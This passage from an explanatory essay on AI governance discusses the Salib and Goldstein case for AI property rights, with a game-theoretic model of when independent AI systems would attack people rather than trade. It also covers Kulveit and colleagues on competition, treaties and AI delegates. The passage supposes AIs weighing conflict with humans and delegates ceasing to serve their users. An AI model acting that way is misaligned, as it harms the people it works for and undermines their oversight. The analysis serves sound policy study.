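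In their illustrative game, a side that attacks alone gains 5,000, while each trade gives both sides 3, so peace yields more than attacking after 1,667 trades. That calculation values future gains as highly as present ones. If each side discounts the future by 4% a year, endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if it brings each side over 200 a year, which takes at least 67 annual trades. With fewer trades, attacking is worth more however long the peace lasts.

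Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument works in the long run only if human labour keeps some value for AI systems. They think comparative advantage could preserve it for a long time, but in a post-labour economy that value would be close to zero. Property rights for AI might therefore reduce the danger of conflict during the transition while letting independent AI systems begin to build up capital, which governments could tax or confiscate. A cautious compromise would allow limited contracts and tax accumulated AI wealth heavily from the start, while people still controlled the courts.

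### Restraining competition and keeping a voice

Each of these measures costs something, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a rule costs, the harder companies will try to get around it. Countries that kept people in charge could also fall behind countries that did not, until the strongest economies were those whose citizens had the least influence. The researchers therefore see limits on AI mainly as stopgaps while people look for something better. Taxes on capital face a milder version of the same problem, because owners can move their wealth to a country with lower rates.

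International agreements are the usual answer, but somebody has to enforce them. The treaties with the Kiowa and the Māori are discouraging precedents, because the stronger party lost little by breaking them. An agreement between powerful states would be more likely to hold, because each could retaliate, but it would protect citizens only if their governments wanted it to. Joe Carlsmith's worry about a central authority strong enough to stop every dangerous competitor also applies here, because citizens would depend on that authority.

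Governments are more likely to want such agreements if their citizens keep an effective voice. Kulveit and colleagues propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, along with AI delegates. The delegates would follow laws and negotiations that are too fast or complicated for people, and argue for what their users want. This would address the objection that people cannot keep up, but a delegate could come to resemble an Osage guardian. People would need the right to replace a delegate and a way to tell when it had stopped serving them.
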